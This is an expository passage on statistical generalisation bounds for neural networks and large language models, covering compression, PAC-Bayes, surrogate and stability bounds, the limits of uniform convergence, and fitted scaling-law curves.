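In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treat tokens rather than documents as the data points, because a training set contains far more of them. Given the preceding text, the difference between the expected and the actual loss on the next token averages zero, so these differences tend to cancel even though the tokens depend on one another. Azuma's inequality turns this into a bound of the same form as Hoeffding's.

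The effect on the penalty is large. LLaMA2-70B has 70 billion parameters, so rounding each to 2 bits gives a 140-billion-bit description. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.2. Multiplying it by a loss range of 15 bits adds about 3 bits to the training loss, well below the 15-bit loss from guessing at random from LLaMA's vocabulary. The model needs no special training and still writes good text after rounding.

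The bound, however, covers only the expected loss when the next token after each context in the training data is redrawn, averaged over those contexts. It does not cover new contexts. If a passage almost determines its next word, the redrawn word will almost always be the one the model saw in training, so a memorised answer counts as a success. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often quite uncertain. They also found that an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks, across GPT-2 models of different sizes. This is weak evidence, since almost any measure that improves with model size would correlate well with that accuracy.

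Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss actually varies. The main penalty in the new bound is C ln V, compared with √(C/2)·ln V in the older form, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is the length of the model's description in nats (natural-log units) divided by the number of training tokens. In their typical case, with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9 and this penalty falls from 2.6 to 1.2 nats. Other terms bring the total penalty to about 1.8 nats, which is added to a training loss of about 2 nats. Random guessing gives a loss of 11 nats.

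A billion parameters no longer make the bound useless, because the number of tokens grows with the number of parameters and C stays constant. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of models and found that it improved with model size. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly. The loss varied less in larger models, and rounding the weights degraded them less.

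They also estimated a model's information content from its training curve. Suppose a sender encodes the training data using the model's successive predictions, while the receiver trains an identical copy. The receiver ends up with both the data and the model, so subtracting the bits needed to encode the data with the finished model from the total sent gives an estimate of the information in the model. On the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count, so for large enough models it would be smaller than a count that assigns a fixed number of bits to each parameter. But a valid upper limit requires subtracting the length of the shortest possible encoding of the data given the model. The finished model's encoding could be longer than that, so the estimate could be too low, and the error bound based on it is not strictly guaranteed.

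### The sparse-feature bound for GPT-2 Small

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, left GPT-2 Small unchanged and reported a bound of 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a dictionary. The dictionary had 24,576 features, and each combination used at most 64. The bound includes a penalty based on the number of possible subsets of the dictionary. They computed the bound at 95% confidence from 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens.

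The table breaks down a nearly identical calculation that gave 14.86 bits. The right-hand column replaces one approximation with an exact count.

| Part of the bound | Reported | Subsets counted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss with the sparse features | 7.35 | 7.35 |
| Difference from the original model's loss | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Inputs that need features outside the subset | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Choice of the subset | 6.96 | 1.47 |
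| Sampling error in the difference | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total, in bits per token | 14.86 | 9.4 |

The chosen subset contains 24,390 features, over 99% of the dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound the logarithm of the number of such subsets by P ln(em/P), or about 24,600, where P is the size of the subset and m is the size of the dictionary. But choosing 24,390 features to keep is the same as choosing 186 to drop, so the exact logarithm is only about 1,090. If the whole dictionary were kept, there would be only one possible subset, and the total would fall to about 7.7 bits.

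No search over subsets is needed, because GPT-2 and the autoencoder were both fixed before the evaluation. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly to the measured loss and adds only about 0.08 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this bound is tighter than theirs, but defend theirs because it links generalisation to the sparsity of the model's internal representations. However, i.i.d. test data would give much the same guarantee for a model with no sparse features. Because their bound does not involve GPT-2's training data, it also can't explain why training did not lead to overfitting.

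The bound of 14.84 bits means that GPT-2 typically gives the correct token a probability of at least 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a uniform guess. The measured loss on the same sequences corresponds to about 1 in 160. The bound also depends on how much data is used to pick the features. It was 14.84 bits with 6,250 sequences, but with about 1,000 it rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because a uniform guess does better. The larger Gemma-2B had a better bound of 13.60 bits, with a measured loss of 6.43 bits and a uniform-guess baseline of 17.97 bits.

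### Where uniform convergence fails

The finite-class, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds all rely on uniform convergence, which means that training and true error are simultaneously close for all the predictors (or posteriors) under consideration. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that this approach can fail completely for learners that generalise well, even when it covers only the predictors that the training method tends to return.

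A simplified version of their example has inputs with one signal coordinate and 100,000 noise coordinates. The signal is 0.0224 for positive labels and −0.0224 for negative ones. The noise is normal, and the noise vector has length about 1. The learner multiplies each of 1,000 training inputs by its label, 1 or −1, and sums the results to get its weights. For a new input, the score times the correct label is about 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 from the noise. The learner makes a mistake only if the noise lowers this value by at least five standard deviations, so the true error is below one in a million.

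Suppose the noise in every training input changes sign while the signals and labels stay the same. Each training input's own noise is part of the weights, so it added 1 to the score before the reversal and subtracts 1 after it. The score drops to about −0.5, and the classifier gets all 1,000 reversed examples wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set is exactly as likely as the original. So for almost every sample, the method could easily have produced a classifier that has a true error near zero but gets every example in that sample wrong. A uniform bound on the gap between true error and sample error has to allow for such classifiers, so it is vacuous.

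One reply is to require uniform convergence only for predictors that fit the observed sample perfectly, as Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2020. This would exclude the bad classifier in the example, which gets every point in the sample wrong. The gap in the example is also harmless because the training error is far above the true error, and an upper bound on true error only has to rule out the opposite case.

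In another reply, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020) compare the trained predictor with a simpler surrogate for which uniform convergence works. In the example here, setting all the noise weights to zero gives a surrogate that predicts the label from the signal and agrees with the trained classifier on nearly every new input. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument is convincing against bounds applied directly to the trained weights of such a learner, but it does not rule out bounds derived through a simpler predictor.

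### Bounds through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues turned this detour into numbers for ordinary, uncompressed networks. A network f can be wrong on an input only if the surrogate h is also wrong there or the two disagree, so

$$R(f)\;\le\;R(h)+P\big(f(X)\ne h(X)\big).$$

Any of the earlier methods can bound the surrogate's error. Measuring the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels, and the exact binomial bound gives an upper limit on it. The table gives the results at 99% confidence for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger one, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. Both tasks have ten classes, so random guessing has an error of 90%.

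| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error of the network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Bound from the size of the weights, no surrogate | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

These bounds are useful and far tighter than those based on the size of the weights. However, the tightest ones come from a held-out test, since the surrogate in the second row learns from one part of the data and is tested on the rest. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 also starts from a network trained on half the data. The part learned afterwards takes up only about 0.03 kilobytes, so the other half mostly serves to test a finished network.

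If the images used to measure disagreement had labels, testing the target network on them directly would give an even tighter bound. At the measured error rates, the exact binomial bound would be about 0.7% for MNIST and 6.4% for CIFAR-10. The surrogate method makes most sense when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. It can also compare two versions of a model without bounding the error of either. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models that classify product reviews with copies rounded to 4 bits per weight, and bounded the difference in true error at about 2%.

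### Fine-tuned language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the original model, Qwen3.5-4B, as fixed and bound only what this training adds. They train a teacher model in the usual way, then train a student model to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update is on average 14,796 times more compressible.

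The earlier compression bounds did not allow for randomness in the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues draw the random numbers separately, so each answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights. The finite-class argument then applies, with one extra term in the bound for the sampling of answers.

The bounds are lower limits on accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. At 95% confidence, they are 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and 6–11% below the fine-tuned student's measured accuracy. A bound is "non-vacuous" here if it is higher than the accuracy of both random guessing and the original model. Including the original model makes the baseline much more useful, because users are choosing between that model and the fine-tuned one.

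The size of the update is perhaps the most informative part. Except on database queries, the main penalty is 7–8 percentage points with roughly 450,000 prompts, which implies an update of about 6,000 to 8,000 bits. That is at most about a kilobyte, which is too small to hold the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so most of the improvement must come from something more general, such as better use of abilities the original model already had.

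The original model is part of the prior, so it must not depend on the training prompts. If its earlier training included some of these public problems, the guarantee does not strictly hold. A test on held-out problems from the same collections would have a similar flaw. Without such overlap, a test on 4,096 fresh problems would have a margin of only 1.9 points by Hoeffding's inequality, and the user could test the more accurate teacher instead of the student.

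### Stability certificates

Algorithmic stability gives error bounds without uniform convergence. If replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than ε, then the gap between true and training error, averaged over training sets, is at most ε. For neural networks, mathematical estimates of ε are usually either very large or based on assumptions that the training violates.

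Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute it instead. At each training step, their method tracks an interval for every weight that contains all the values the weight could take if up to k training examples were replaced. It then uses the final intervals to calculate how much the loss could change. A correction extends the result from the observed training set to the average over training sets. With the default setting and 95% confidence, the correction multiplies the bound by about 3.9 at every sample size.

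This paper reports bounds far tighter than earlier ones that were also guaranteed to be valid. The models include small image classifiers and a small classifier for hateful tweets that uses the output of frozen language models such as Gemma-4-E2B. The certificate for the tweet classifier does not cover the language model. The intervals widen with each layer, so the bounds get looser in deeper networks. Unlike the other recent work, the paper defines no random-guessing baseline for its bounds.

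The guarantee also applies to the average gap over possible training sets, which may differ from the gap of the model in use. An appendix gives a bound for the individual model. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound's main term is about 246 times the largest change in loss that replacing the entire training set could cause, so the bound is informative only if training hardly affects the model.

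### Why a held-out test is usually tighter

A held-out test evaluates only one predictor, so ln|H| is zero. With 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The bound for the network compressed to 400,000 bits would require about 930 million training examples to reach the same margin.

Examples held out for testing cannot be used for training, which matters when labels are scarce. Even then, a bound computed from the training data is rarely tighter than one from held-out data. Suppose a user has only 200 labelled messages. Holding out 100 gives a margin of 12 percentage points. Training on all 200 and using the finite-class bound gives the same margin only if the class has at most 20 predictors, which might be enough for a filter with one threshold but not for a network.

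Training-data bounds have the advantage of holding for all predictors at once, so a team can adjust its network any number of times without invalidating the bound. Reusing a test set repeatedly, by contrast, gradually makes its result unreliable.

Error bounds can also help explain why learning works. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds for their compressed models got worse, as one would expect if generalisation depends on structure in the text. But a bound can be a poor guide to which model is better. The bound for compressed GPT-2 Small is far lower than for the ordinary version, although the ordinary version predicts text far more accurately.

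### Fitted scaling curves

Developers of language models usually predict performance from fitted curves instead of bounds. They train many models of different sizes and fit a formula for the loss in terms of the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

As N and D grow without limit, the last two terms vanish and the loss approaches E, the irreducible loss. If the formula is right and the models can represent the true distribution of text, E is the Bayes risk, which for this loss is the average unpredictability of the next token.

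Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors published the best-known fit in 2022, with E = 1.69 nats per token. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors reconstructed part of the data from the published plots and found that the original formula fitted them poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82. They also judged the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow, since intervals of that width would require over 600,000 training runs, and the original authors probably had fewer than 500. The two formulas predict these losses:

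| Parameters and tokens | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Both unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The predictions differ by at most 0.05 nats at the two finite sizes but by 0.13 in the limit. Training beyond 70 billion parameters could lower the loss by up to 0.25 nats under the first fit and 0.16 under the second. A 2023 fit by Niklas Muennighoff and co-authors, on a different collection of text, gave a limit of 1.87. Limits from different collections are not directly comparable, because some text is harder to predict and how a program splits text into tokens also affects the loss per token.

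E is neither an upper nor a lower bound. No theorem guarantees that the loss will keep following the curve, so a larger model could do worse than the formula predicts. A different architecture could reach a loss below E if part of the fitted value comes from limitations shared by all the models in the fit. Confidence intervals for E account for measurement noise but are normally calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct.

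Finzi and colleagues similarly extrapolate the variation in loss that enters their bound, fitting it as 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54), which approaches 0.27 as N grows. At the sizes they tested, they could calculate the bound from measured variation. For a larger model, a bound based on the fitted curve is a forecast until someone trains the model and measures the variation.
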